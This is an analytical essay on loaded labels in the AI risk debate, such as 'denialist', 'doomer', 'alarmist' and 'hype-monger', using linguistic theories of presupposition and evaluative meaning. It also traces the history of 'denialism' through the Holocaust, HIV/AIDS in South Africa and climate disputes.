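# Loaded labels in the AI risk debate: "denialist", "doomer" and "hype-monger"

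## What a label takes for granted

A loaded label describes a person or a view but also carries a judgement, or a claim nobody has argued for. Such labels are common in the debate about artificial intelligence. Critics call people who think AI may well cause human extinction, or a catastrophe on that scale, "doomers" and "alarmists". Those people in turn call anyone who thinks the danger is slight or unproven a "denialist" or an "AI risk denier". People use the charge of "hype" against both companies that advertise what their systems can do and researchers who warn about it. Each side complains, often with reason, that the other side's labels assume the very point in dispute.

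In 2025 the online magazine Big Think published an essay by the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg titled "The rise of AI denialism". The title has no verb and is not a statement, but to make sense of it a reader has to assume that AI denialism exists, that it is growing, and that some fact about AI is so well established that rejecting it counts as denial rather than ordinary disagreement. Many more people read titles than essays, so most readers meet these assumptions without the arguments an essay can give for them.

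The title also doesn't specify which fact the denialists reject. It could be a claim about capability, meaning what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do, or a claim about risk, meaning how likely AI is to cause serious harm, up to human extinction. Rosenberg had mainly capability in mind, but other writers use much the same phrase for people who find talk of extinction fanciful. A person can accept one kind of claim and reject the other. Someone may expect AI systems to outdo every human mathematician and still see no real chance that they will end the world. Someone else may think current systems are mediocre, and dangerous for that reason, because hospitals and armies will trust them too far. Calling either of them an "AI denialist" leaves people to guess which claim that person rejects.

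People in the field often express the risk claim as a number called P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. The number is imprecise, since two people who both give 10 percent may have different catastrophes and deadlines in mind, but it allows for degrees, which none of the labels do.

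### Tests for a presupposition

Linguists call what the headline's reader has to grant a presupposition. This is something a sentence takes for granted, and usually still takes for granted when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten classes of words and constructions that regularly trigger presuppositions, and describes the list as a small sample. It includes verbs like "know" and "stop", as well as definite descriptions, which are phrases of the form "the so-and-so". The Big Think title consists entirely of a definite description.

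Take the sentence "Smith has stopped exaggerating what AI can do." It conveys that Smith used to exaggerate and that he no longer does. Three small changes pull these apart:

- Smith has not stopped exaggerating what AI can do.
- Has Smith stopped exaggerating what AI can do?
- If Smith has stopped exaggerating what AI can do, the panel should invite him.

The negation, the question and the conditional all convey that Smith used to exaggerate, but none commits the speaker to the view that he is accurate now. Linguists say that the presupposition of past exaggeration "projects" out of these constructions, while the ordinary content of the sentence does not.

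Another test is how a hearer can object. If someone replies "No" or "I doubt it", they dispute only the claim that Smith has stopped, and the speaker will assume they agree that Smith used to exaggerate. Potts (2025), in *Presupposition*, a handout for a linguistics course at Stanford, explains that a hearer who wants to dispute the background typically has to interrupt the conversation and reopen the question, with a reply such as "Hey, wait a minute, Smith never exaggerated." The courtroom joke "Have you stopped beating your wife yet?" depends on the same effect. Cummins, Amaral and Katsos (2012), in *Experimental Investigations of the Typology of Presupposition Triggers*, use it as their example of a loaded question, because a listener can take either "yes" or "no" as an admission.

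The tests are imprecise. Cummins and colleagues point out that people can use "hey, wait a minute" to object to almost any precondition of a remark, however obscure, and perhaps even to the main claim if it is surprising enough. Projection is also weaker in some settings, including reports of belief, which matter for journalism. "The king thinks it's the knave that stole the tarts" normally suggests that somebody stole the tarts, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a speaker might say it knowing that the tarts were only hidden. In the same way, "Smith's critics think he is a denialist" can attribute the assumption to the critics alone, while a reporter who writes "Smith is a denialist" adopts it.

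### How a presupposition becomes agreed

A presupposition affects what philosophers call the common ground, the things that the parties to a conversation treat as accepted for its purposes. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. People can accept something they do not believe, whether for the sake of argument, out of politeness, or because correcting it would take too long.

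New material can enter the common ground without anyone asserting it. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) called this accommodation. If somebody says something that requires a new presupposition, then within limits that presupposition comes into existence at that moment, provided nobody objects. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and doesn't change the count to four by walking. In conversation, the score tends to change so that whatever the speaker just did counts as correct play. Lewis also saw that the players may be opponents. In a debate, each side tries to get the other to presuppose parts of its case.

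Most accommodation is harmless. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know she had a sister, but he now accepts that she does, and he will go on accepting it even if he rejects her claim by replying, "You don't have to pick her up – she can take a bus." He is right to accept it, because he can presume that Alice knows whether she has a sister.

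Loaded labels differ on that last condition, because nobody has the kind of authority over the dangers of AI that Alice has over the existence of her sister. Accommodation is also supposed to fail when the new material is contentious or remarkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a frequent observation, and Potts illustrates it with the sentence "My giraffe ate my homework." Whether AI is gravely dangerous is about as contentious as anything in the debate, so on the standard theory a label that presupposes an answer ought to stop the conversation.

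This condition sometimes stops a presupposition from being accepted, but many uses of these labels escape it. When readers already agree with the writer, the presupposition isn't contentious among them. Lewis's proviso that nobody objects is also trivially met in print, because someone reading a headline can't interrupt. Objecting also takes more effort than staying silent. Deigan (2022), in *Stupefying*, describes accommodation as happening by default. Hearers typically accept a presupposition unless someone explicitly challenges it, and they often accept it even when they reject the main claim. He reports the philosopher Rae Langton's view that such "back-door" moves are hard to block partly because attention is elsewhere.

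Deigan argues that plainly asserted content can also go unchallenged when people do not understand it. His example is a 1920s advertisement for radium water. Customers seem to have accepted its talk of alpha rays and revitalizing forces without knowing what it meant. A reader with only a vague idea of what an "AI risk denialist" denies may similarly accept the phrase, and the grammar of presupposition is then only part of the explanation.

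Texts that aim to persuade seem to rely on indirect wording. *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021) reports a count over roughly a million characters, divided equally among eight kinds of text. Implicit constructions with doubtful content took up 21 percent of the length of the political speeches and 0.08 percent of the university lessons. The count includes insinuation and vagueness as well as presupposition, and somebody had to judge which contents were doubtful, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The count also doesn't show whether the wording persuades anyone. People can accept a presupposition for the length of a conversation without believing it, and experimenters such as Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition*, have tested whether that acceptance turns into belief.

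### Four situations

Stalnaker represents the common ground as the set of possible situations that the parties have not yet ruled out. When they accept a statement, they rule out the situations in which it is false. We can use this model to work out exactly what a label does.

Let E be the proposition that the evidence settles that AI is gravely dangerous. Suppose that two people are talking about a man called Smith, and that they have agreed on nothing so far. Four situations are open:

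1. The evidence settles it, and Smith rejects that.
2. The evidence settles it, and Smith does not reject that.
3. The evidence does not settle it, and Smith rejects the claim that it does.
4. The evidence does not settle it, and Smith does not reject the claim that it does.

Now one of them says, "Smith is an AI risk denialist." Suppose this remark presupposes E and asserts that Smith rejects E, a simplification that the tests support only up to a point. For the remark to make sense, the hearer must first set aside situations 3 and 4, in which E is false. The assertion then narrows the remaining two to situation 1.

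If the hearer disagrees and answers "No, he isn't", only situation 2 remains. The linguist Irene Heim, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, treats negation as subtracting the situations the plain sentence would leave from the starting set. The plain sentence only applies to a set that already excludes 3 and 4, so the subtraction is {1, 2} minus {1}. Smith's defender has cleared him of denialism by placing him among those who do not reject E, which leaves E unchallenged.

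Two other ways of talking about Smith show what the label adds.

| Sentence | Left open if the hearer agrees | Left open if the hearer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Smith is an AI risk denialist." | 1 | 2 |
| "Smith rejects the claim that the evidence settles it." | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| "The evidence settles it, and Smith rejects that." | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |

The neutral description in the middle row leaves the state of the evidence open whichever way the hearer answers. The sentence in the last row makes the same claims as the label, and a hearer who agrees with either ends up with the same beliefs. The two differ only in their effect on a hearer who disagrees. Someone who asserts E risks having it disputed, while someone who uses the label avoids most of that risk.

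Smith presumably thinks he is in situation 3, where he rejects E and is right to do so. He can't express this by answering "yes" or "no". E is also a claim about what the evidence settles, not about what is true or likely. Someone in situation 3 might have a P(doom) of 20 percent and favour strict regulation, while thinking that nobody has yet shown the danger to be real. Calling this person a "denialist" groups them with people who think the whole subject is nonsense.

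Labels used against people who warn about AI risk work the same way. In "Jones has fallen for the AI doom hype," the definite description presupposes that the warnings are exaggerated, and the sentence asserts that Jones believes them. A friend who answers "No, she hasn't" makes Jones sound sensible but doesn't challenge the claim that the warnings are exaggerated. If Jones thinks the warnings are accurate, she again can't say so with a one-word answer.

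A hearer can easily avoid this by adding a reason to the "no", as in "No, because there is nothing settled to deny." Cummins and colleagues expect such answers to sound better with some triggers than with others. Someone must have smoked in order to stop smoking, so "No, she didn't use to smoke" gives a sufficient reason for the "no". With "again", the background is logically separate from the main claim, so a "no" directed at it should sound odder. "Denialist" resembles "stop", because Smith cannot be a denialist if nothing is established. The longer answer brings situations 3 and 4 back into consideration, but it also changes the subject from Smith to the evidence, which takes time and may look like evasion.

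### The words one by one

Not all the labels fit the pattern of the example equally well, and it is worth going through them separately.

"Denialist" suggests that the thing denied is true, although the verb "deny" does not. A speaker who says "Smith denies that AI is dangerous" takes no position on whether it is. Potts lists "deny" with "reject" as a verb that neither presupposes nor asserts the clause after it and leaves the speaker's own view unknown. The phrase "in denial" comes from psychology, where it means refusing to face something real. "Smith is in denial about the dangers of AI" therefore conveys that there are dangers, and so do "Smith isn't in denial about the dangers of AI" and "Is Smith in denial about them?" "Denialist" works like this phrase, which is why nobody calls geographers flat-earth denialists, even though they deny that the earth is flat. Still, "denialist" is a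 weaker presupposition trigger than "stop", since it is natural to say "Smith is no denialist, since the matter is wide open".

"Hype" means exaggerated claims about a technology. Someone who calls a claim hype is usually asserting that it is exaggerated, and a listener can simply disagree by saying, "That isn't hype, the system really does it." But phrases like "the hype about AI agents" or "beyond the hype" take the exaggeration for granted, and a reply about AI agents leaves that assumption unchallenged. With all these labels, the position of the word in a sentence often matters more than the choice of word. "Are the doomers right?" at least leaves the answer open, while "What the doomers get wrong" presupposes that they get something wrong.

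The ending "-monger" adds a motive. A monger was once simply a trader, and still is in "fishmonger", but in newer compounds such as "warmonger" and "scaremonger" the ending implies a disreputable trade. An exaggeration can be an honest mistake, but a hype-monger deals in exaggerations and presumably gains by it. The charge is therefore partly about the technology and partly about what the accused knew and stood to gain, and each part needs different evidence. Checking whether the accused was right about the technology does not settle the second part, because people are sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong whether or not they have something to sell. Someone who says "He isn't a hype-monger" could be disputing either part.

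Calling someone an "alarmist" implies that the alarm is unwarranted. A defender can dispute that directly by saying, "She isn't an alarmist, the place is on fire," so the word is less evasive than its reputation suggests. But it also assumes a threshold for how probable a disaster must be before a warning is justified, and speakers who use the word seldom state theirs. If people warn of disasters that each have a 10 percent chance of happening, about nine in ten warnings will look alarmist afterwards, even if all of them were justified.

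"Doomer" contains the fewest factual claims of the three labels. Saying "Jones isn't a doomer" doesn't commit the speaker to any unargued claim about AI. The word conveys scorn, or at best amusement, by turning a belief into a type of person. It shifts attention from why Jones thinks there is, say, a 15 percent chance of catastrophe to what Jones is like. It also turns a probability into a yes-or-no matter without specifying a threshold. Someone with a P(doom) of 10 percent may well be called a doomer, even though she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the catastrophe will not happen.

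| Label | What comes with it | Does a plain "no" remove it? | Question that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denialist | The rejected claim is well established | Usually not | Established by what evidence? |
| Hype | The claims are exaggerated | Yes, except in phrases like "the hype about AI" | Which claim, and how far off is it? |
| Hype-monger | The speaker exaggerates for gain | Only in part | What shows that the speaker knew better? |
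| Alarmist | The alarm is unwarranted | Yes | How large a risk would justify this warning? |
| Doomer | Scorn, and a type of person | No | What probability, of what outcome, by when? |

### Three accounts of the judgement in a word

The analysis so far has relied on presupposition. There are other theories of how a word comes to express a judgement, and one of them probably fits some of the labels better.

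A rival account starts from swear words. Potts argues in *The expressive dimension* that words like "damn" and "bastard" convey an attitude, such as contempt, separately from what they describe. This kind of meaning is now usually called expressive content. Expressives reveal the speaker's perspective, change the mood of a conversation as soon as they are uttered, and are very hard to paraphrase. In Potts's theory, a context includes an emotional setting as well as a stock of information. An expressive changes that setting directly, without putting forward a proposition for anyone to accept or refuse as part of the common ground.

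"Doomer" fits this description fairly well. It is hard to spell out what the word adds to "person with a high P(doom)". The "hey, wait a minute" test also supports this, since people don't object to the word by saying "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that Jones was ridiculous." They say something more like "Don't call her that." But the fit is imperfect, because some people with a high P(doom) cheerfully call themselves doomers, without any scorn. The word also has a descriptive part that people can dispute in the ordinary way, by pointing out that Jones's estimate is only 2 percent.

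The projection tests cannot distinguish between the two accounts. In his handout, Potts warns against concluding that whatever survives negation must be a presupposition. "I don't want any friggin' broccoli in my dinner!" contains a negation and still expresses irritation, but nobody would call that irritation a presupposition. The tests can show that a judgement survives negation, but not why it does.

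The remaining account comes from moral philosophy, where "thick" terms are words like "courageous" or "lewd" that describe and evaluate at once. "Alarmist" and "denialist" look like thick terms. Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of such words' meaning. Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, argues that it is not, based on how people treat words they find objectionable. Those who reject Catholic sexual morality do not call conduct "lewd". If badness were part of the word's meaning, they could just say "that isn't lewd", but they are uneasy with the denial too, because it still uses the word. Oscar Wilde was willing to call a certain story disgusting and horrible but would not discuss whether it was blasphemous: "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." Väyrynen also considers explanations by presupposition and by implication in context, and finds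 none of them clearly superior.

*How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends the older view against Väyrynen, arguing that many thick concepts, if not all, entail an evaluation. There is also some experimental evidence. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, speakers could cancel the evaluation in positive thick terms but not in negative ones. Adding "but I don't mean that as a criticism" after a negative word seems not to work. The study was about ordinary moral vocabulary. If the finding carries over to the labels in the AI debate, which are all negative, a writer who says that "alarmist" is meant neutrally is unlikely to cancel the criticism.

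On balance, the presupposition account suits "denialist" best, expressive content suits "doomer", and "alarmist" and "hype" look like thick terms whose evaluation is mostly explicit. The boundaries are blurred, and a single utterance can do several of these things at once. The accounts suggest different replies. Someone who objects to a presupposition can name it and ask for the evidence. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo remarks that denying you will pick up your guru at the airport is not denying that you have a guru, which you would have to deny separately. Evidence does little against contempt, so the better reply there may be to restate the view without the noun. Someone who rejects the evaluation built into a word can refuse the word, as Wilde did, though they may seem to be dodging the question.

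### Bentham and Stevenson

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, described loaded labels long before linguists had tests for them. In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824) he called them "question-begging appellatives". Aristotle had listed begging the question as a fallacy, but Bentham thought he had missed the most effective way to commit it, which is to do it with one word. Bentham sorted words into neutral, eulogistic (praising) and dyslogistic (dispraising). One of his examples is "innovation", then a term of abuse in politics. It meant a bad change, so an opponent who called a reform an innovation condemned it without giving an argument. Calling a warning "alarmist" does the same.

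Unlike Bentham's labels, those in the AI debate change meaning. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how such changes work in a 1938 article, *Persuasive Definitions*. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotional force largely unchanged, and so redirects people's approval or dislike. In Stevenson's example, a speaker who says that true "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, not wide reading, wants listeners to admire sensitive people as they used to admire well-read ones.

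"Doomer" can be widened from people certain of extinction to anyone who gives it a 10 percent chance, and stay just as scornful. "Denialist" can be widened further. In public health, denialism means rejecting a well-established finding with rhetorical tactics that imitate real debate, and the word gets its force from cases where the finding was a documented crime or the known cause of a disease. A forecast of what future machines will do is a different kind of claim, and the two sides disagree about whether evidence can establish one as firmly.

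## How "denialism" became a charge in history and medicine, to 2009

For most of its history "denier" was a religious word. According to Yale Climate Connections' *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On*, the Oxford English Dictionary dates it to 1475 and gives phrases such as "Deniers of Christ Jesus". Only believers had a use for the word in this sense, since an atheist does not think he is denying a truth. "Denier" therefore already presupposed that what was being denied was true, and the same presupposition makes "denialist" hard to answer.

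In Prospect's *Words that think for us* (2010), the British philosopher Edward Skidelsky calls denial "the secular form of blasphemy" but traces its modern use mainly to Freud and the psychological sense of the word. He says the phrase "in denial" entered general use in the early 1990s, and that "Holocaust denial" was its first political application. These dates don't quite fit, because according to Mémorial de la Shoah's *The meaning of words*, the historian Henry Rousso had already proposed the term "negationism" at the end of the 1980s. Rousso objected to the name that people who said the Nazi genocide never happened had chosen for themselves.

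### Historians refuse the word "revisionist"

In a 2006 letter to the New York Times, *Holocaust deniers shouldn't be called revisionists*, Lipstadt and Medoff pointed out that the name "revisionist" recalled the respected historians of the 1920s who had disputed the usual accounts of the First World War. "Revisionist" is also a loaded label, though a flattering one, because it suggests that the person is correcting the record.

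Deborah Lipstadt, a historian at Emory University, rejected the name "revisionism" for Holocaust denial in her 1993 book *Denying the Holocaust*. The Los Angeles Times article *Historian Takes On Ranters, Ravers of 'Holocaust Revisionism'* (1993) quotes her reason: "revisionism is what all legitimate historians engage in". She wrote that they do so on the basis of facts that nobody can seriously dispute, such as that slavery and the Black Plague happened. On this view, a historian can argue about how the Nazis organised the killing, or how many people died at one camp, without denying the Holocaust.

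Lipstadt also refused to debate deniers. Times Higher Education's *A second world war of words* quotes her argument that they want to be "the other side" and that "simply appearing with them on the same stage accords them that status." Her evidence that such status matters was anecdotal. In *Assault on History, Insult to Truth*, an extract from the book in Education Week (1994), she describes students who thought teachers should at least mention denial as a "controversial" but somewhat valid view.

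Others who found denial repugnant disagreed with Lipstadt about tactics. When deniers sent advertisements to American student newspapers, some Jewish students saw printing them as a matter of free expression, according to Political Research Associates' *Encountering Holocaust Denial* (1994). The Los Angeles Times reviewer thought deniers had become too dangerous to ignore, and noted that Lipstadt's book refutes them very well. Her position is more consistent than that remark suggests, since a book can answer deniers' claims without giving them equal space to make their case.

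### "Dissidents" and "denialists" on HIV

The medical dispute that did most to spread the word "denialism" began in a scientific journal. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued in *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (1987) that retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, are common and usually harmless. Most of his argument concerned cancer, but he also suggested that HIV does not cause AIDS. Smith and Novella (2007), in *HIV Denial in the Internet Era*, trace later versions of that claim to his publications.

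It would be unfair to call Duesberg's 1987 paper denialism. He was a brilliant virologist and "not an obscure crank", as The New York Review of Books put it. He also published before the US National Academy of Sciences called the evidence on HIV "scientifically conclusive", which The Conversation's *Climate change logic lost in translation* dates to 1988. Even firm defenders of the concept exempt such work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Subterranean War on Science* holds that publishing dissent in the peer-reviewed literature is not denial.

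As the evidence later grew, people who rejected HIV as the cause of AIDS changed what they would accept as proof. Smith and Novella describe how members of this movement argued in the 1980s that AIDS drugs did not prolong survival. When new drug combinations did prolong it in the 1990s, they stopped treating survival as a test. They also changed their rival explanation. Duesberg had blamed "poppers", a recreational drug. After people who had never used poppers developed AIDS, others in the movement blamed a longer list of drugs, and eventually the AIDS medicines themselves.

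People labelled AIDS denialists preferred "sceptics", "rethinkers" or "dissidents", and some thought "AIDS denialism" as bad as a racial slur, according to Wilson (2009), in *Is it wrong to call AIDS denialists "AIDS denialists"?*. "Dissident" isn't neutral either, because it brings to mind people whom a state punishes for telling the truth, and so suggests that power, not evidence, keeps the AIDS dissidents' view from being accepted. In July 2000 Times Higher Education wrote of "dissidents", while The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (2000) called the same camp "disruptive denialists".

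By then the dispute had reached the South African government. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki said that the AIDS drug zidovudine was toxic and that the state would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and in 2000 he convened a panel to discuss it. Scientists and doctors replied with *The Durban Declaration*, published in *Nature* shortly before an international AIDS conference in Durban. The Canadian AIDS Society's *Responding to HIV Denialists* puts the number of signatories at 5,228, from 84 countries.

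The declaration lists its evidence before it mentions any opponents. People who receive contaminated blood develop AIDS, for example, while those who receive screened blood do not, and drugs that block the virus in a test tube also delay the disease in patients. The text then expresses regret that "a few vocal people continue to deny the evidence", but it never uses the noun "denialist". According to Health-e News' *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS* (2000), Jerry Coovadia, who co-convened the conference, said that the drafters had used the "least offensive language" possible and had not meant to attack Mbeki.

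### Counting the deaths

The South African government went on to restrict the use of nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to baby, although the manufacturer had offered it free. It also held up a grant of 72 million dollars to the province of KwaZulu-Natal, and the health minister promoted garlic, beetroot and lemon juice as remedies. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, worked out what the delay had cost between 2000 and 2005. For each year they calculated:

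lives lost = AIDS deaths × (share of patients the state could feasibly have treated − share it did treat)

In 2005 about 320,000 people died of AIDS. The researchers judged that the state could have treated 50 percent of those in need, but it treated 23 percent, so they counted 320,000 × 0.27, or 86,400, of that year's deaths as avoidable. The total for the six years was 334,300. They cautiously assumed that treatment added an average of 6.7 years to a patient's life, which gives about 2.2 million lost years. A similar calculation found that nevirapine could have prevented HIV infection in some 35,000 babies.

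A "life lost" in this calculation is a person who died without those extra years, not someone who would otherwise have escaped AIDS. The total also depends heavily on the share of patients the state could have reached by 2005. It falls to 226,800 if that share was 40 percent and rises to 503,300 if it was 70 percent. Neighbouring Botswana reached 85 percent, so the central assumption looks modest.

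Other methods give totals of the same order. According to AIDSTruth, the economist Nicoli Nattrass compared national policy with that of the Western Cape, a province that defied it, and estimated that 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 could have been prevented. A later model, *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, found that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014 and that a swift programme could have prevented 2.20 million. The difference of about 480,000 deaths covers several years after Mbeki left office in 2008, so it can't confirm the earlier estimates exactly.

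Chigwedere and colleagues say that the government went "against consensus scientific opinion" and show what followed, without calling anyone a denialist.

### The definition and the five tactics

The general concept owes much to two American brothers, the lawyer Chris Hoofnagle and the physiologist Mark Hoofnagle. At first it had little to do with science. *Denialists' Deck of Cards* (Hoofnagle, 2007) humorously applied "denialism" to libertarian policy groups that obstruct any consumer protection reform, whatever the facts. Two months later, *What is Denialism?* (Hoofnagle and Hoofnagle, 2007) set out a broader framework. Its definition, which Wilson reproduces, covers rhetorical tactics that imitate legitimate debate when a speaker has few facts against "a scientific consensus" or "overwhelming evidence to the contrary".

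Diethelm and McKee (2009) brought the idea into public health in *Denialism*. They adopted the brothers' account and added that the aim of denialism is to reject "a proposition on which a scientific consensus exists". Their footnote credits Wikipedia for that clause. *The Denialism Frame* (2016), a critical essay, points out that Wikipedia's article in turn cites Diethelm and McKee for the claim that denialists behave alike across subjects.

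Diethelm and McKee describe five tactics. The examples below are theirs, except Fred Leuchter, whom the sociologist Keith Kahn-Harris discusses in Eurozine's *Unreasonable doubt*. The last column lists honest conduct that can look much like each tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Honest conduct that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Alleging a conspiracy | A tobacco company described research on smoking as the product of an "anti-smoking industry" that manufactures evidence | Exposing a real conspiracy |
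| Fake experts | Leuchter, an execution technician with no forensic training, wrote a report disputing the gas chambers at Auschwitz | Citing a qualified expert who disagrees with colleagues |
| Selectivity | Campaigners against vaccination cite a study of 12 children, although 10 of its 13 authors retracted the suggested link with autism | Giving more weight to one unusually good study |
| Impossible expectations | Philip Morris promoted a standard under which even a doubling of the odds of a disease would be too weak to show a cause | Asking for better evidence before a costly decision |
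| Misrepresentation and fallacies | Smoking advocates called their opponents "nico-nazis" because Hitler backed some anti-smoking campaigns | Making an ordinary mistake in reasoning |

The resemblances matter because some conspiracies are real. Diethelm and McKee themselves describe one. In the 1980s Philip Morris recruited scientists, whom it called "Whitecoats", to cast doubt on the harm from second-hand smoke, and worked through front organisations that hid their links to the industry. Their account of fake experts is weaker because it defines them as people who claim expertise but whose views are "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge". By that standard, disagreement alone can turn a real expert into a fake one. Missing training, as in Leuchter's case, or concealed payment is a better sign, because anyone can check it without first deciding who is right.

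Under this definition, nobody can be a denialist unless a consensus already exists, so the label can't help to establish one. Suppose a writer argues that Smith cherry-picks studies, that Smith is therefore a denialist, and that the claim Smith rejects must therefore be well established. This is circular, because the writer has to know that the claim is well established before calling Smith a denialist. Smith's tactics don't show that the claim is well established either, since people also use cherry-picked studies and bad analogies to defend things that are true. The Hoofnagles' alternative, "overwhelming evidence", leaves more room for abuse, because each side in a dispute can believe that its own evidence is overwhelming.

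### The case for the word

Some disputes are staged, and calling them "disagreements" is misleading. A tobacco executive who pays scientists through a front organisation wants the public to see a debate, and he succeeds even if his scientists lose every exchange. Diethelm and McKee argue that ordinary debate works only if both parties will look at the evidence as a whole and accept the principles of logic. When one party won't, they advise scientists to stop arguing about the subject and expose that party's tactics, but they also say it would be wrong to deprive denialists of a voice.

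The Hoofnagles go further, writing that people "probably shouldn't argue" with denialism at all. The blog post *Denialism: it's a tactic, not an ideology* (2010) quotes the passage. Smith and Novella think it right to exclude HIV denial from public forums because it can lead to deaths, but they admit that exclusion feeds deniers' complaints of persecution. Exposing tactics also has a drawback. An audience that learns only that a speaker cherry-picks evidence still doesn't know what causes AIDS, whereas the Durban Declaration told readers that HIV does.

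### The case against it

Skidelsky's main objection is that accusing someone of denial is a judgment about their motives. It suggests dishonesty or self-deception, and so discredits the person without refuting the view. The Hoofnagles reply that "denialism" refers to tactics and is neither name-calling nor a psychological diagnosis. Their definition supports this, but in the same text they also judge motives, writing that denialists "aren't interested in truth". Diethelm and McKee likewise list greed, ideology, faith and eccentricity as motives.

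Sometimes documents prove bad faith, as with the tobacco companies, but in other cases the suspicion looks wrong. Christine Maggiore, who led an American group that rejected HIV as the cause of AIDS, was HIV-positive herself. She took no antiretroviral drugs during pregnancy and breastfed her children, and her daughter died of HIV-related pneumonia in 2005. Smith and Novella criticise her severely, but a mother who took such risks with her own family probably believed what she said. Kahn-Harris thinks that Mbeki, too, arguably began with legitimate reservations about the drug industry. Both were wrong, however sincere they were, which is a good reason to leave motives out of the definition.

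Another objection is that the word borrows the moral weight of the Holocaust. Defenders can answer that "denier" is centuries older, but readers respond to a word's present associations, and Diethelm and McKee mention the Holocaust parallel on their first page. A better defence is that the stakes can be comparably grave, as the South African deaths show. But the same moral charge still doesn't apply. Lipstadt and Medoff describe Holocaust denial as a mask for antisemitism, which makes it an attack on the victims, whereas some of the people who rejected the science on HIV were patients. A writer who relies on the Holocaust association to condemn someone is also using a milder form of the "nico-nazi" trick.

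Kahn-Harris defends the word "denialism" but worries about stretching it to cover critics of genetically modified food or Western medicine, some of whom start from reasonable concerns. He quotes the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who objected to equating the Holocaust with global warming because one is an established historical fact and the other is partly a debate about future outcomes.

### Three conditions for a fair use

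The objections show how the word goes wrong, and the tobacco and HIV cases show that it sometimes fits. Together they suggest three conditions for using it fairly:

1. The proposition that the person rejects is specific and settled.
2. The person evades the evidence, for instance by changing the test whenever the evidence meets it.
3. The accuser has grounds for both claims that do not depend on the label, or on the mere fact that the person disagrees.

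Cohen's distinction bears on the first condition, which is harder to meet for a forecast, including one about AI, than for a past event. Settling a broad proposition also does not settle every related claim. By 2000 it was settled that HIV causes AIDS, but how best to pay for treatment in a poor country was still an open question. The second condition concerns conduct over time, so a single bad argument does not meet it, and applying it does not require judging whether the person is sincere. The third condition rules out the circular argument about Smith.

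Duesberg's 1987 paper does not meet the first two conditions. The later campaign against HIV science meets all three, since anyone can examine the blood-transfusion evidence and the shifting tests. The conditions also distinguish between two people who might have sounded alike in 1999. A doctor who warned of zidovudine's side effects was repeating what researchers had documented when they tested it on AIDS patients. Someone who cited those side effects as proof that the drug was useless, and ignored a separate trial in which it protected babies from infection, could fairly be called a denialist.

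## "Denier", "sceptic" and "alarmist" in the climate debate, from 2006

By 2006 the word "denier" had spread to the dispute over global warming, where the two sides had been arguing about labels since about 1990. People who doubted the mainstream science usually went by "sceptic", which scientists regard as a compliment. These doubters called their opponents "alarmists", which also began as a compliment. According to Yale Climate Connections, Edmund Burke coined the word in 1793, when he urged his allies to remain "vigorous alarmists" about the French revolutionaries.

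### "Greenhouse sceptics" in the Australian press

One of the earliest labels was "greenhouse sceptic", which Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren (2015) traced in *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press*. They found 252 items containing the phrase in the news database LexisNexis from 1989 to 2013, 158 of them from Australian newspapers. Its use peaked in 1990, 1997 and 2006. They closely read 50 newspaper articles from those three years and grouped what they found into themes, discussing doubtful interpretations until they agreed.

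The phrase came from the United States. In 1989 the journal *Science* ran an article about the meteorologist Richard Lindzen, headed "Greenhouse skeptic out in the cold", that called him an "iconoclast". An Australian newspaper picked up the story and repeated "iconoclast". An iconoclast smashes religious images, so the compliment to Lindzen implied that his colleagues were worshippers. John Daly, a self-taught Australian critic of climate science, made the comparison with religion openly in a book that year, writing of "False Prophets" and "the Cult of Experts". In 1990 the science journalist Tom Gosling asked in print whether the greenhouse effect was a "false prophecy", and quoted dissenters who thought scientists had made it up to get research grants.

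Presenting climate science as a cult goes further than calling it alarmist. Someone who calls a forecast alarmist still has to argue about the size of the danger. But cult members all agree with each other, so if climate science is a cult, agreement among climate scientists, however wide, is no evidence that they are right.

Scientists complained that the charge of alarmism left them no good option. The president of an Australian scientific congress told Gosling that people would ridicule scientists who had warned of the warming if it turned out to be mild, and would blame scientists for ten lost years if they kept quiet and it turned out to be serious. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that any particular warning was justified.

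In 1997 the American journalist Ross Gelbspan published a book whose publisher said that oil and coal companies were paying scientists to pose as "greenhouse sceptics". Jaspal and colleagues found that sceptics in Australia nevertheless began to use the name with pride. Newspapers wrote of "greenhouse bullying" by mainstream scientists, and one described a visiting American senator as a "self-confessed greenhouse sceptic".

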